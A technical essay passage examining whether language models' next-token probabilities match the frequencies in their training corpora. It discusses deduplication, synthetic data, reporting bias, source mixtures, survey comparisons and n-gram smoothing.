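Ettinger and colleagues built the pool from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which cover mid-2013 to late 2024 and contain 252.6 billion documents. Rule-based filters removed about 85% of these documents. The largest group removed, 103.4 billion documents, were too short or too long, so a very short page supplies no terms.

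Removing duplicates then reduced the remaining 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Two thirds of the 38.7 billion were exact copies of others. A further pass removed near-copies, defined by how many short word sequences two documents share, and a final pass cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more within documents.

Deduplication changes the target from a count of copies to something closer to a count of distinct texts. Suppose ninety copies of one page name Sydney as Australia's capital, while ten independently written pages name Canberra. Deduplication reduces Sydney's share of the occurrences from 90% to one in eleven, or about 9%.

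Whether the deduplicated count better reflects how many people hold a view depends on why the copies existed. Someone who reposts an article may be endorsing it, in which case deduplication removes evidence of their opinion. But copies also arise when a crawler returns to the same page, which is not evidence that more people agree with it. Removing exact copies within each snapshot eliminated 24% of the documents, and removing them across snapshots eliminated another 43%, so repeat visits probably caused much of the repetition.

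The team kept the version with the latest crawl date from each group of near-copies. If a website corrected "Sydney" to "Canberra" and changed little else, the corrected page would normally replace the old one instead of being counted alongside it. If the latest copy was the one with the mistake, the same rule would discard the correct version.

Deduplication never removes every copy, and the remaining copies affect models in ways that simple counting doesn't predict (see "Contexts that occur once, and how probabilities are smoothed").

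Ettinger and colleagues then reintroduced repetition. They cite evidence that widely copied documents tend to be better, but they had discarded that signal, so they used a classifier to choose what to repeat. They trained it to distinguish ordinary web text from four collections of instructions, explanations and chats, including a million logs of conversations with ChatGPT. Within each of 24 topics, they dropped the 40% of web text with the lowest scores and sampled the rest at a rate that rose with the score, up to seven copies for the top 5%. If the mix needs as many tokens from a topic as the pool has, a top 5% repeated seven times would supply 35% of that topic's tokens.

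The classifier is simple and works from the words on the page, so it can't check whether a claim is true. A page about Australia that reads like a helpful explanation could be counted seven times, and one in the bottom 40% could be left out, whichever city each names as the capital.

In tests, one-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens predicted the answers to test questions better with this kind of repetition than with filters that kept only the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the text. On question answering, the loss was 1.000 bits per byte, compared with 1.031 for the best of these filters. This gain in answer quality came from moving the target further from the frequencies on the web.

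### Text that machines have rewritten

Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite documents or to write new ones based on them. After pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, a stage known as midtraining. About 57% of those tokens come from sources that they label synthetic.

Some of these sources contain many documents derived from a small number of originals. To make one, the team had a model write 100 new problems for every problem in an existing collection of mathematics questions. Another consists of question-and-answer flashcards made from Reddit posts. The flashcards average fewer than 60 tokens each, so they account for 43% of the documents in midtraining but only 6% of the tokens.

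How much a rewritten page counts can depend on which model rewrote it. An earlier project used a Llama model to rewrite a set of math web pages and got 2.3 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the exercise with a Qwen model and got 5.6 billion, which they attributed to Qwen being "chattier". The second version contributes more than twice as many terms to the loss, although it contains no additional human writing.

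The Youtu team produced rewrites on a much larger scale, using a model to restate documents in new words and randomly chosen styles, which yielded 500 billion tokens. Near-copy detection looks for shared sequences of words, so it may well miss a thorough rewrite. If a corpus contains both the original and the rewrite, one author's claim counts twice.

Selection can also favour rare claims. *Youtu-VL 2.0* observes that standard quality filters discard the obscure pages where rare facts are concentrated. The team recovered such pages and linked those that gave incompatible accounts of the same subject. It then checked each account against its original documents and authoritative public sources, and had human annotators review it. This produced 220,000 records, or 3 billion tokens. The training data for these facts therefore depends on the outcome of the checks as well as on how many pages made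 each claim.

For another 30 billion tokens, on Chinese characters, pronunciation and word puzzles, the team had several models answer each question independently. Where the models disagreed, they voted anonymously on which answer went into the corpus. The team says that this establishes agreement between the models, not that their reasoning is correct, and it had people audit a sample of the results.

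## What the frequencies measure: sentences, not beliefs or events

Once developers have fixed the documents and their weights, every continuation has a definite frequency in the corpus. That frequency measures how often sentences appear there, whereas an opinion poll counts people who believe something and an actuary counts how often something happens. Calling the corpus frequencies a poll makes it easy to confuse these three counts, which can differ greatly.

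Wagner and Abend use the shape of the Earth as an example, with rough figures from a 2022 survey of American adults: 80% say that it is round, 10% that it is flat, and 10% that they are not sure. The shares of sentences in a corpus could be quite different from these shares of people, since few of the 80% ever have a reason to write that the Earth is round, while some of the 10% who say it is flat may write about it constantly. A model that matched the survey would produce the claim that the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten, perhaps worded with complete confidence, but we can't work out from the survey how often a model that matched the corpus would do so.

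### Green bananas

People usually leave out what their readers already know. The philosopher Paul Grice made it a principle of conversation that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Text therefore over-represents unusual things, an effect known as reporting bias.

In the best-known example, *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books corpus, or about 4.3 times as frequent. "Yellow banana" makes up only 19% of the combined uses of the two phrases, although most people agree that bananas are typically yellow. Writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana because "banana" already implies it.

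The same paper measured the effect for 521 common objects. Crowdworkers rated how often each object comes in each of eleven colours. In Google Books, a colour word precedes 5.6% of the mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, but 20.3% of the mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. Paik and colleagues then had GPT-2 and two other families of language models fill in the colour in sentences such as "Most bananas are …". On average, the models' colour rankings correlated more closely with the Google Books frequencies (about 0.63) than with the crowdworkers' ratings (0.40 to 0.43).

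So the models were closer to what people write than to what people see, as the poll claim predicts. But the test is loose, because Google Books is not the corpus these models learned from, and "green banana" is a different piece of text from "Most bananas are green". Someone who writes "Most bananas are" is probably explaining bananas to a reader who may not know about them, and so has a reason to say "yellow". Later papers, including Wagner and Abend's, cite this work for the claim that language models are biased towards green bananas, but the 332% figure comes from counts of phrases in books, not from any model's output.

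A larger corpus doesn't remove reporting bias, because more text written in the same way has the same proportions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, a study of models that learn from captioned images. They cite an older finding by Gordon and Van Durme that "people murder" is a more likely phrase than "people breathe". They estimate that in LAION, a collection of about two billion web captions, only 0.1% of captions describe where things are in relation to each other, while 3.2% contain the word "black". The proportions did change when annotators were given more detailed instructions, which produced two to three times as many captions with counts and positions for the same set of photographs.

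### Three ideal answers about a coin

Wagner and Abend distinguish three tasks: estimating the distribution of the text itself (the source distribution), predicting the best response, and estimating a target distribution, such as that of events in the world, from text that reports them imperfectly. Each task has its own ideal output, which they illustrate with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and people who write about its tosses write "heads" 70% of the time.

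| Task | Example of a prompt | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the source distribution | "I tossed the coin and it landed on" | "heads" in 70% of samples, "tails" in 30% |
| Estimate the distribution of events | "What is this coin's probability of heads?" | "60%" in every sample |
| Predict the best response | "Guess how the next toss will land." | "heads" in every sample |

As with the cities in the toy corpus, always guessing the more likely outcome is right more often (60% of cases) than guessing each outcome in proportion to its frequency (52%).

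The poll claim concerns the first row. The 70% there would equal the coin's 60% only if the writers saw each toss and always reported it faithfully. Wagner and Abend list three ways this fails: writers omit what they consider obvious, deceive, or observe badly.

Frequency matching can also produce the other two outputs if the corpus contains the right kind of text. Suppose it includes many guesses about this coin by people who know its bias. Sensible guessers all write "heads", so the corpus frequency of "heads" after a request for a guess is 100%. A model that always gives the same answer may therefore still be matching its corpus, and asking a model about frequencies is different from measuring its probabilities. After "The keys to the cabinet", Wagner and Abend expect a model to give "are" a probability roughly equal to its share of the continuations in the training data. If the prompt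 instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the right answer is "are" every time, provided that it is the most frequent continuation.

The share of people who give an answer also differs from the probability that the answer is right. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If one person answers and the other 100 copy, the majority is right only 60% of the time. A corpus frequency of 60% is compatible with either case.

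### Real coins and reported coins

Researchers have measured nearly everything relevant about ordinary coin tosses except the frequencies in the corpus. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports the frequency of the event, a coin landing heads. In the study, 48 people tossed coins of 44 kinds 350,757 times and got 175,421 heads, or 50.0%.

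In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several small language models 50 openings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model gave "heads" the higher probability. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt stating how often the coin lands on heads, and varied the percentage. The base models generally kept giving "heads" a probability of about 60% to 80%, regardless of the stated percentage.

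Wagner and Abend attribute this to the predominance of heads in the training data. They may well be right, but Gupta and colleagues did not count heads and tails in any corpus. Their evidence is that some models' vocabularies have a single token for "heads" but split "tails" in two, which suggests that "tails" is rarer in the text used to build the vocabulary. Two of the model families they tested, OLMoE and Pythia, have public training data, so someone could count the words there. Without that count, the result shows that the models' probabilities differ from the frequency of the event, but not whether they equal the frequency of the words in the text.

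When Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) told six chat models to flip a fair coin, at temperature 1, between 81% and 100% of the answers were heads. People show a similar preference when they make tosses up. The paper, *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, cites experiments in which over 80% of people who imagined a series of tosses started with heads, though they presumably knew that a coin is fair. One possible source of the preference is the phrase "heads or tails", which always has heads first. A corpus also contains many tosses that nobody made, in stories, jokes and textbook exercises, and they count as much as reports of real ones.

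### The prompt selects the writers

A corpus mixes many kinds of writers, and a prompt that is common among some and rare among others changes whose text counts.

Sort the occurrences of a context x by source, so that each belongs to exactly one source s. Let n_s(x) be the number of occurrences in source s, and n_s(x, y) the number of those where the continuation y follows. The totals over all sources are n(x) and n(x, y). The corpus frequency of y is then

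P(y | x) = n(x, y)/n(x) = Σ_s [n_s(x)/n(x)] × [n_s(x, y)/n_s(x)],

because n_s(x) cancels in each term. The first factor is the share of the occurrences of x that come from source s, and the second is the frequency of y within that source. In the notation of probability,

P(y | x) = Σ_s P(s | x) × P(y | x, s).

The answer is an average of the sources' answers, weighted by how much of the matching text each supplies. Bayes' rule shows what determines the weights:

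P(s | x) = P(s) P(x | s) / Σ_t P(t) P(x | t).

Here P(s) is the source's share of the whole corpus, and P(x | s) is how common the prompt is within it.

Suppose that forums supply 80% of the text on some subject and assert a claim 60% of the time, while journals supply 20% and assert it 5% of the time. If a prompt is equally common in both, the model's target is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 49%. If the prompt is rephrased in technical language that is 20 times as common in journals, the weights become 0.8 for forums and 0.2 × 20 = 4 for journals, so journals supply 4/4.8, or 83%, of the matching text. If each source still asserts the claim at the same rate as before, the target falls to about 14%.

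| Prompt | Weight of forums | Weight of journals | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both | 80% | 20% | 49% |
| 20 times as common in journals | 17% | 83% | 14% |
| 20 times as common in forums | 99% | 1% | 59% |

Sources differ in vocabulary, spelling and layout, so any of these features of a prompt can shift the weights on different sources, even if the prompt doesn't mention journals or ask for accuracy. If a person phrases a question the way believers in a rumour would, the model is more likely to repeat the rumour.

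Long prompts rarely occur word for word in any source, so a real network has to estimate the weights from the prompt's features. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed that a network can learn to do this without author labels. He generated an imaginary encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, including the contradictions. He then trained a small network on the articles. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. The network's internal state also encoded the kind of author, which a simple classifier could identify with 98% accuracy from the state at the fifth token of an article.

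*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, a theoretical paper from 2021, similarly concludes that when the pretraining text comes from a mixture of processes, worked examples in a prompt let the model infer which process it should continue.

In both studies the researchers built the sources to be distinct, and real prompts may not select a source as cleanly. For example, when Gupta and colleagues tested base models on biased coins, stating the coin's bias hardly changed the models' probabilities, but listing actual results did. Three example tosses brought Llama 3.1 8B much closer to the intended bias, though even 100 did not fully close the gap.

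### Whether the claim can be wrong

One objection to the formula is that it makes the poll claim compatible with any answer, so the claim can't explain why a model gave one answer rather than another. A corpus of trillions of tokens includes people saying almost anything. If a model gives a surprising answer, a defender of the claim can always reply that the prompt must have selected the people who say that.

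This is a fair complaint about much casual use of the idea. The formula is an identity that holds for any text, however it is divided, so it can't be evidence for anything. Anyone who chooses the sources and weights after seeing the answer can reproduce any rate between those of the lowest and highest sources, which in the example above means any rate from 5% to 60%.

But in the poll claim, the prompt and the corpus fix the weights. P(s | x) is the share of the prompt's occurrences that come from source s, which anyone with the training data can count. For the technical prompt, the claim predicts 14%. A model that answered 49% would refute it, even though some weighting of forums and journals would give 49%. For prompts too long to occur verbatim, a researcher must first decide which passages are similar enough to count. The more that decision depends on the model's answer, the less testable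 the claim is.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) came close to such a check in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used other language models to classify them. In the pretraining mix of Olmo 3, 3.8% of the sampled documents leaned left, 2.2% leaned right, and the rest were neutral or had no political content. Across all the datasets, including those for post-training, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to about 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones.

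They then scored the documents on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. Each score was the number of documents in favour minus the number opposed, divided by the sum of the two. They scored the models on the same issues using 239 statements from European voting advice websites. Each statement came in 72 versions, and they sampled 30 answers to each version at temperature 1. The corpus and model scores had a correlation of 0.88, and the relationship was already present in most of the base models.

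This is better evidence than the banana count because it compares models with the data they were trained on, but it doesn't confirm the poll claim. The correlation uses only eight issues. A model whose scores were all half those of its corpus would also have a correlation of 1 without matching a single frequency. Ceron and colleagues found that the pretraining corpora take very similar stances, so a model's answers might correlate about as well with a corpus it wasn't trained on. They also counted stances over the whole sample rather than in text resembling the prompts, so they didn't test the selection of sources.

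### Comparisons with opinion surveys

More often, researchers compare models with surveys of people. These studies measure how well a model represents a population's beliefs. They bear only indirectly on the poll claim, because even a model that matched its corpus perfectly would disagree with a survey wherever people who write differ from people who don't.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They compared the probabilities the models gave the answer letters with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to the general population's than any model's were. The base models resembled one another, and were closest to people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. Santurkar and colleagues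 suggest that this is because the base models all learned from snapshots of the internet and so imitate similar pools of writers. Several of OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people, and one typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's.

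Later studies found that the order and labelling of the options affect the results of reading off answer letters, so the method partly measures how often "A" follows "Answer:" in text of that format. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having models answer 59 of Pew's economic questions in free text, as if in an interview. Another model then sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The study tested three base models and their post-trained versions, first with no group specified and then with six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants.

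The base models were closer to the survey than their post-trained versions in every comparison, but on average about a quarter of a base model's answers would still have to move to a different option to match the human distribution. By this measure, the base models beat a uniform guess, with 25% on each of the four options, in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 of 21 on a measure that gives credit for near misses, such as "a fair amount" when people said "a great deal".

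The differences between groups are more encouraging for the idea that prompts select writers. Pairs of groups that were far apart in the survey tended to be far apart in the base models' answers, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75. But the differences were only about 70% as large as the real ones. (In the post-trained models they were about twice as large as the real ones, which suggests caricature.)

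Imperfect selection would produce this kind of shrinkage. Suppose that naming a group gives 70% of the weight to text by its members and leaves 30% on a common pool of other text. If groups A and B give an answer with frequencies a and b, and the pool gives it with frequency c, the model's answers for the two groups differ by

(0.7a + 0.3c) − (0.7b + 0.3c) = 0.7(a − b).

Grief-Albert and colleagues did not test this explanation, and random errors in sorting the replies would also shrink the differences. The survey dates from 2019, while the models' training data runs to 2024 or 2025, so some of the mismatch may reflect real changes in opinion.

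The researchers also asked each model directly what percentage of a group would choose each option, which Wagner and Abend call estimating a target distribution. Post-training generally improved these estimates. The share of answers that would have to move was 22.3% for the larger Olmo base model, 18.5% for its post-trained version, and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested. Someone who wants to know what Americans think about the economy would therefore do better to ask an assistant for an estimate than to sample opinions from a base model and count them.

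## Contexts that occur once, and how probabilities are smoothed

The examples so far rely on contexts that recur, such as the one shared by the ten documents about the capital of Australia. But after a few words most text is unique, so the corpus contains only one continuation, even if the writer could have continued in many other ways. To answer a new question, a model has to use counts from other contexts, and its answer depends on which ones it uses.

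### How soon text becomes unique

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10²⁸ different six-token sequences, and a corpus of a trillion tokens can contain at most a trillion of them. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, so this calculation doesn't show how often sensible ones recur. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) measured that directly in *Infini-gram*. They built an index for counting token strings of any length in corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a string are adjacent and a program can count them by finding the first and the last.

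They indexed 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and papers. They tested the index on separate documents from the same collection, after removing indexed documents that overlapped heavily with the test set. At each position in a test document, they found the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurs in the index. The median run was only six tokens long.

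At more than half of the positions, the index contained only one continuation of that longest run. Counting gives this continuation a probability of 100%, but it matched the actual next token only about 75% of the time. Any one of the other cases would make the loss infinite, because counting gives the actual next token a probability of zero.

### What a perfect match would look like

Suppose a corpus consists of a billion different documents of 1,000 tokens each. A model that matches the corpus frequencies in every context gives each document a probability of one in a billion. Its loss on a document is ln 10⁹, or 20.7 nats, which averages 0.021 nats per token. Almost all of this loss comes from the first few tokens, when the text could still belong to several documents. Once the text fits only one document, the model gives each remaining token a probability of 1, so it reproduces the rest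 of the document exactly.

Real models have a much higher loss than the reciting model. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 405B on excerpts from the Pile. If a token averages four bytes, that is about 1.5 nats per token, roughly seventy times the reciting model's loss.

Much of this difference is desirable. Text is partly unpredictable because a writer can usually continue a sentence in several ways. A model can get its loss below that level of unpredictability only by memorizing how particular documents continue. Badger and Neligeorge offer a proof that models trained to approach the entropy of their training data generalize better than models trained to go below it. They also trained small models using estimates of how unpredictable each token was, and these generalized better than models trained without the estimates.

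### The corpus and the population

Statisticians would treat the corpus as a sample from a population distribution, a hypothetical distribution of text from which the same writing, crawling and filtering could have produced a different corpus. Suppose that in the population, a certain long context continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time and with "Sydney" 30% of the time. A corpus that contains the context only once will show either 100% Canberra or 100% Sydney, and three in ten such corpora will show Sydney. With ten occurrences, the share of Canberra in the corpus typically differs from the true share by about 14 percentage points, and with 1,000 occurrences by about 1.4.

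The poll claim can therefore mean either that a model matches the corpus or that it estimates the population. These two targets are nearly the same for a common context. For a context that occurs once, matching the corpus requires giving all the probability to whatever its one author typed next, while matching the population requires estimating what other authors would have typed.

Theorists usually adopt the second. For example, *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats the training documents as independent draws from a distribution and evaluates a model by how well it predicts the last token of a new document from the same distribution.

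This population is arguably fictional, since web pages are not sampled independently, and they copy each other and go out of date. Developers can still approximate the population loss by setting some documents aside and measuring the model's loss on them. A model that only recites its training text would have a very high loss on these documents.

### One pass or several

Whether training aims at the corpus or the population depends partly on how often it repeats the data. Let θₜ be the network's parameters just before step t, and Bₜ the batch of text used in that step. If the documents are independent draws from the population and training uses each of them only once, Bₜ has had no influence on θₜ. The network is in effect taking a test on new material, so the expected loss on the batch is the population loss:

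E[ L(θₜ; Bₜ) | θₜ ] = L_pop(θₜ).

The batch loss before the update is an unbiased estimate of the population loss, and so is its gradient of the population gradient. In a single pass, gradient descent therefore follows the slope of the population loss, with some noise, even though it only uses the corpus.

After the update, the parameters depend on Bₜ. If training uses the same batch again, its loss will tend to be lower than the loss on new text, and its gradient will partly reflect chance features of its documents. With many passes, training increasingly minimizes the loss on the corpus itself, which is lowest when the model has memorized the text.

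Actual pretraining is somewhere between a single pass over the corpus and repeated passes. Olmo 3's training repeated some web pages up to seven times, and deduplication misses some copies. Even a true single pass only moves the network towards the population distribution, without guaranteeing that it gets there.

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Timothy Nguyen (2024) trained a transformer with 1.4 billion parameters on TinyStories for ten passes. It began to overfit after around four, meaning that its loss on new stories rose while its loss on the training stories kept falling. He also measured its loss when it could use only the last few tokens, up to seven. With two or more tokens of context, this loss eventually rose on the training stories as well as on new ones. Nguyen interprets this as the network using its capacity to memorize long contexts at the expense of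 the statistics of short ones, which are the contexts that recur in new text.

### Which contexts count as the same question

Suppose someone prompts a model with "My daughter has a geography test tomorrow. The capital of Australia is". The corpus doesn't contain this text, so we have to estimate the probabilities of the next word by counting what follows other contexts. The following table shows four ways of choosing those contexts, with invented counts.

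| Contexts included in the poll | Occurrences | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those ending in "Australia is" | 3,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Those ending in "The capital of Australia is" | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| Any wording of the question | 500 | 85% | 12% |
| Any wording, in text about school | 40 | 95% | 5% |

Every row is a correct count from the same corpus. Philosophers of probability call the problem of choosing between such rows the reference class problem. The cross-entropy loss doesn't solve it, because two models that agree on every context in the corpus but disagree about this prompt have the same loss. Any preference between the models has to come from something else, such as the design of the network or the way gradient descent adjusts it.

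Held-out text helps in choosing between methods. If estimates pooled over all wordings predict new documents better than estimates pooled over exact endings, that is a good reason to prefer them. But the test covers only methods someone has thought to try, and it compares their average performance, so the best one may still be wrong about this prompt.

So "the model polls its corpus" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies which contexts the poll treats as the same.

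### Discounting and backoff

Language models before neural networks used explicit rules to handle rare or unseen contexts. The simplest rule, backoff, removes tokens from the start of the context until the remaining context occurs in the corpus. With Liu and colleagues' index, backoff can start from a context of any length. The resulting model predicted the actual next token 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a model that used only the last four tokens.

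Backoff alone takes the counts of the longest match at face value, even if there is only one. Absolute discounting corrects this by subtracting a constant d from every count and giving the probability this frees to a shorter context. For a token w that follows context c at least once,

P(w | c) = [n(c, w) − d] / n(c) + λ(c) × P(w | c′),

where c′ is the context without its first token. The weight λ(c) is d times the number of different tokens that follow c, divided by n(c). A token that never follows c gets only the second term.

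For the ten documents in the toy corpus, subtracting d = 0.75 from each count lowers Canberra's from 7 to 6.25 and Sydney's from 3 to 2.25. Their shares become 0.625 and 0.225, which leaves 0.15 to distribute according to the shorter context. If the shorter context gives Canberra 0.8, Sydney 0.15 and other tokens 0.05, the final probabilities are 0.745 for Canberra, 0.2475 for Sydney and 0.0075 for everything else.

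| Occurrences of the context | Counts of its continuations | Shares after discounting | Left for shorter contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 7 and 3 | 0.625 and 0.225 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 700 and 300 | 0.699 and 0.299 | 0.0015 |

If a context occurs 1,000 times, its smoothed probabilities are almost the same as the corpus frequencies, but if it occurs only once, three quarters of the probability comes from shorter contexts. This is sensible because Liu and colleagues found that when a context has only one recorded continuation, that continuation is often wrong.

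The value of 0.75 has an empirical basis. In 1991, Kenneth Church and William Gale compared two 22-million-word samples of newswire text. Pairs of words that occurred four times in the first sample occurred an average of 3.23 times in the second, and the shortfall was about the same for other small counts. Discounting therefore moves the probabilities away from the corpus frequencies to bring them closer to those of the population.

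### How a network shares counts between contexts

A neural network has no explicit backoff rule. It shares information between contexts because it uses the same parameters for all of them.

The last layer shows how this works. The network turns each context c into a vector h(c), and has a vector u(v) for each token v in the vocabulary. The logit of v, its score before softmax, is the dot product u(v) · h(c). Suppose that token w follows c in the training text. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes u(v) by

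η × [1(v = w) − q(v | c)] × h(c),

where 1(v = w) is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The vector u(v) also helps determine the logit of v in any other context c′, which therefore changes by

η × [1(v = w) − q(v | c)] × [h(c) · h(c′)].

The dot product h(c) · h(c′) determines how much this layer's update from training on context c changes the logits after c′. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the dot product is zero and the update leaves the logits after c′ unchanged. If the vectors are identical, the update changes the logits equally after both contexts. If h(c) · h(c′) is 80% of h(c) · h(c), training on "Canberra" after c raises its logit after c′ by 80% as much as after c.

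This calculation treats the context vectors as fixed, but training also adjusts the layers that compute them, so the network learns which contexts to treat alike. Backoff can only combine contexts that end in the same words, whereas a network can also combine "The capital of Australia is" with "Australia's seat of government is" if it gives them similar vectors.

Sharing of this kind can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. A table of counts needs a row for every possible context, so the number of rows grows exponentially with context length. Yüksel and Flammarion (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction*, analyse sequences in which each token depends on the previous k tokens. They show that if the functions a model can represent are fairly smooth, the error of a model trained on next-token prediction depends on the complexity of those functions and need not grow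 exponentially with k.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines a prediction horizon, the longest context a model can make good use of given the number of tokens it was trained on, and uses it to predict how fast the loss falls as the training data grows.

Networks and literal counts also make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues looked at tokens to which Llama 2 had assigned very low probability. The longest match in their index still favoured the right token in more than 20% of these cases, and in about half of the cases where that match had only one continuation. Meta hasn't published Llama 2's training data, so the model may not have been trained on some of the matching passages.

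### Comparing a transformer with n-gram rules

Earlier studies had found that language models' probabilities correlate with n-gram probabilities, especially early in training. Nguyen compared a transformer's next-token probabilities with counts from its own training data, using a large family of rules for turning a context into a count. Each rule goes through the last few tokens, up to seven, and does one of three things with each:

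- **Keep** it, so that only passages with the same token in that place count.
- **Drop** it, as if it weren't there.
- **Marginalize** over it, so that passages with any token in that place count.

For the context "the tired dog", keeping all three words gives the ordinary frequencies of what follows that phrase. Marginalizing over "tired" also counts what follows phrases such as "the brown dog" and "the furry dog".

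Nguyen measured the distance between a rule's probabilities and the model's by adding up the absolute differences over the vocabulary and halving the sum. The result, between 0 and 1, is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two equal. His main model had 160 million parameters and was trained for four passes over TinyStories.

He first took about 6,000 seven-token contexts from the training data, some very common and some unique, and compared the model's predictions with those of the rule that keeps all seven tokens. The distance between them was smaller for contexts that occurred more often, as frequency matching predicts, but it varied widely except for the most common contexts. For contexts that occurred once, some of the model's predictions were close to the recorded continuation, while others had almost nothing in common with it.

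Many of these misses occurred because the network behaved as if it had backed off to a shorter context. When Nguyen allowed rules that use only the last few of the seven tokens, one of them often matched the model well. He also trained five copies of the model on the same data in different orders. Where the copies made similar predictions, some rule usually fitted those predictions, even if the context was rare.

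He then tested the rules on new text, picking for each token the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. For Wikipedia, he used a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained in a single pass over 4.4 billion tokens.

| Comparison with the model's predictions on new text | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Same top choice, best rule for each token | 79% | 68% |
| Same top choice, plain backoff | 57% | 44% |
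| Distance, best rule for each token | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Distance, plain backoff | 0.47 | 0.60 |

(For the top row, he picked rules by the largest difference on any single token. Picking them by the distance defined above gives 78% and 65%.)

The 79% and 68% are less impressive than they look, because Nguyen chose among hundreds of rules after seeing the model's answer. He says that the rules describe predictions without explaining them, and that his method can't be used to predict which rule will fit. Plain backoff is the fairer test because it fixes the contexts beforehand, and it matches the model's top choice only about half the time.

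The distances matter more for the poll claim than the top choices do. Even with the best rule for each token, 27% of the model's probability on TinyStories and 39% on Wikipedia would have to move to other tokens for the model to match the counts. Simple pooling of passages that share particular words therefore explains a good deal of what these models do, but the probabilities it gives are still far from theirs.

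### Later comparisons

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used Liu and colleagues' index to extend the comparison to 1,418 training snapshots of models with up to 12 billion parameters. For words in sentences that were absent from the training data, they compared the models' probabilities with n-gram probabilities from that data, using backoff where necessary.

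Early in training, the models' probabilities followed each word's overall frequency. They then followed its frequency after the one preceding word, then after the preceding two, and so on up to four, the longest context the study included. As the match with longer contexts improved, the match with shorter ones declined, and it declined further in larger models.

Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict the models' log-probabilities from a word's overall frequency, its frequency after the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the rest of the context. Together these explained up to 98% of the variation early in training, when the models had learned little beyond word frequency. The figure later fell, but never below 50%. Similarity in meaning improved the predictions even when the two frequencies were taken into account, as one would expect if networks also pool contexts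 that differ in wording.

Fully trained models still gave common words more probability than the counts for four-word contexts warranted. Smoothing would have this effect because it mixes in word frequencies from shorter contexts. Noise in the counts would also have this effect, because a word's overall frequency can then stand in for what those counts measure badly. The study can't separate these explanations.

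Results on model size are mixed. Michaelov and colleagues found that small models eventually match the longer n-grams about as well as large ones. But *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the correlation with five-word sequences fell from 0.57 in a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 in one with 2.8 billion. That study's counts came from Wikipedia rather than the models' whole training corpus, which may explain the difference.

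Even if the corpus doesn't determine how to pool contexts, different kinds of network seem to pool them in much the same way. Michaelov and colleagues trained three architectures on the same text in the same order. From the 80th training step onwards, the log-probabilities the models gave to words had correlations of at least 0.93 between architectures.

In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) compared many kinds of model on TinyStories, limiting the context to a fixed number of tokens, up to 31. Transformers and Mamba, another modern architecture, reached nearly the same loss at each length. Das and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the loss is close to the true entropy of the text given that much context. Models based on raw counts or on infini-gram's longest match did worse as contexts grew longer.

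This supports the view that networks estimate the population rather than copy the corpus. The evidence is limited because the stories are simple and two models can have the same average loss while disagreeing about individual contexts. Such disagreements could matter a lot on contested questions, where few passages are relevant.

### Copied passages

We can use exact copies of passages to test whether a model matches the frequencies in its corpus, without needing a pooling rule. If the model matched them, a passage that occurs ten times in the corpus would appear in generated text ten times as often as a passage that occurs once.

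Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel checked this in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), using models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They had the models generate large amounts of text and looked for 100-character sequences that also occur in the training data. They then scaled the results to an amount of text equal to the training data. At that scale, a model that had memorized everything would generate each sequence exactly as often as it occurs in the training data.

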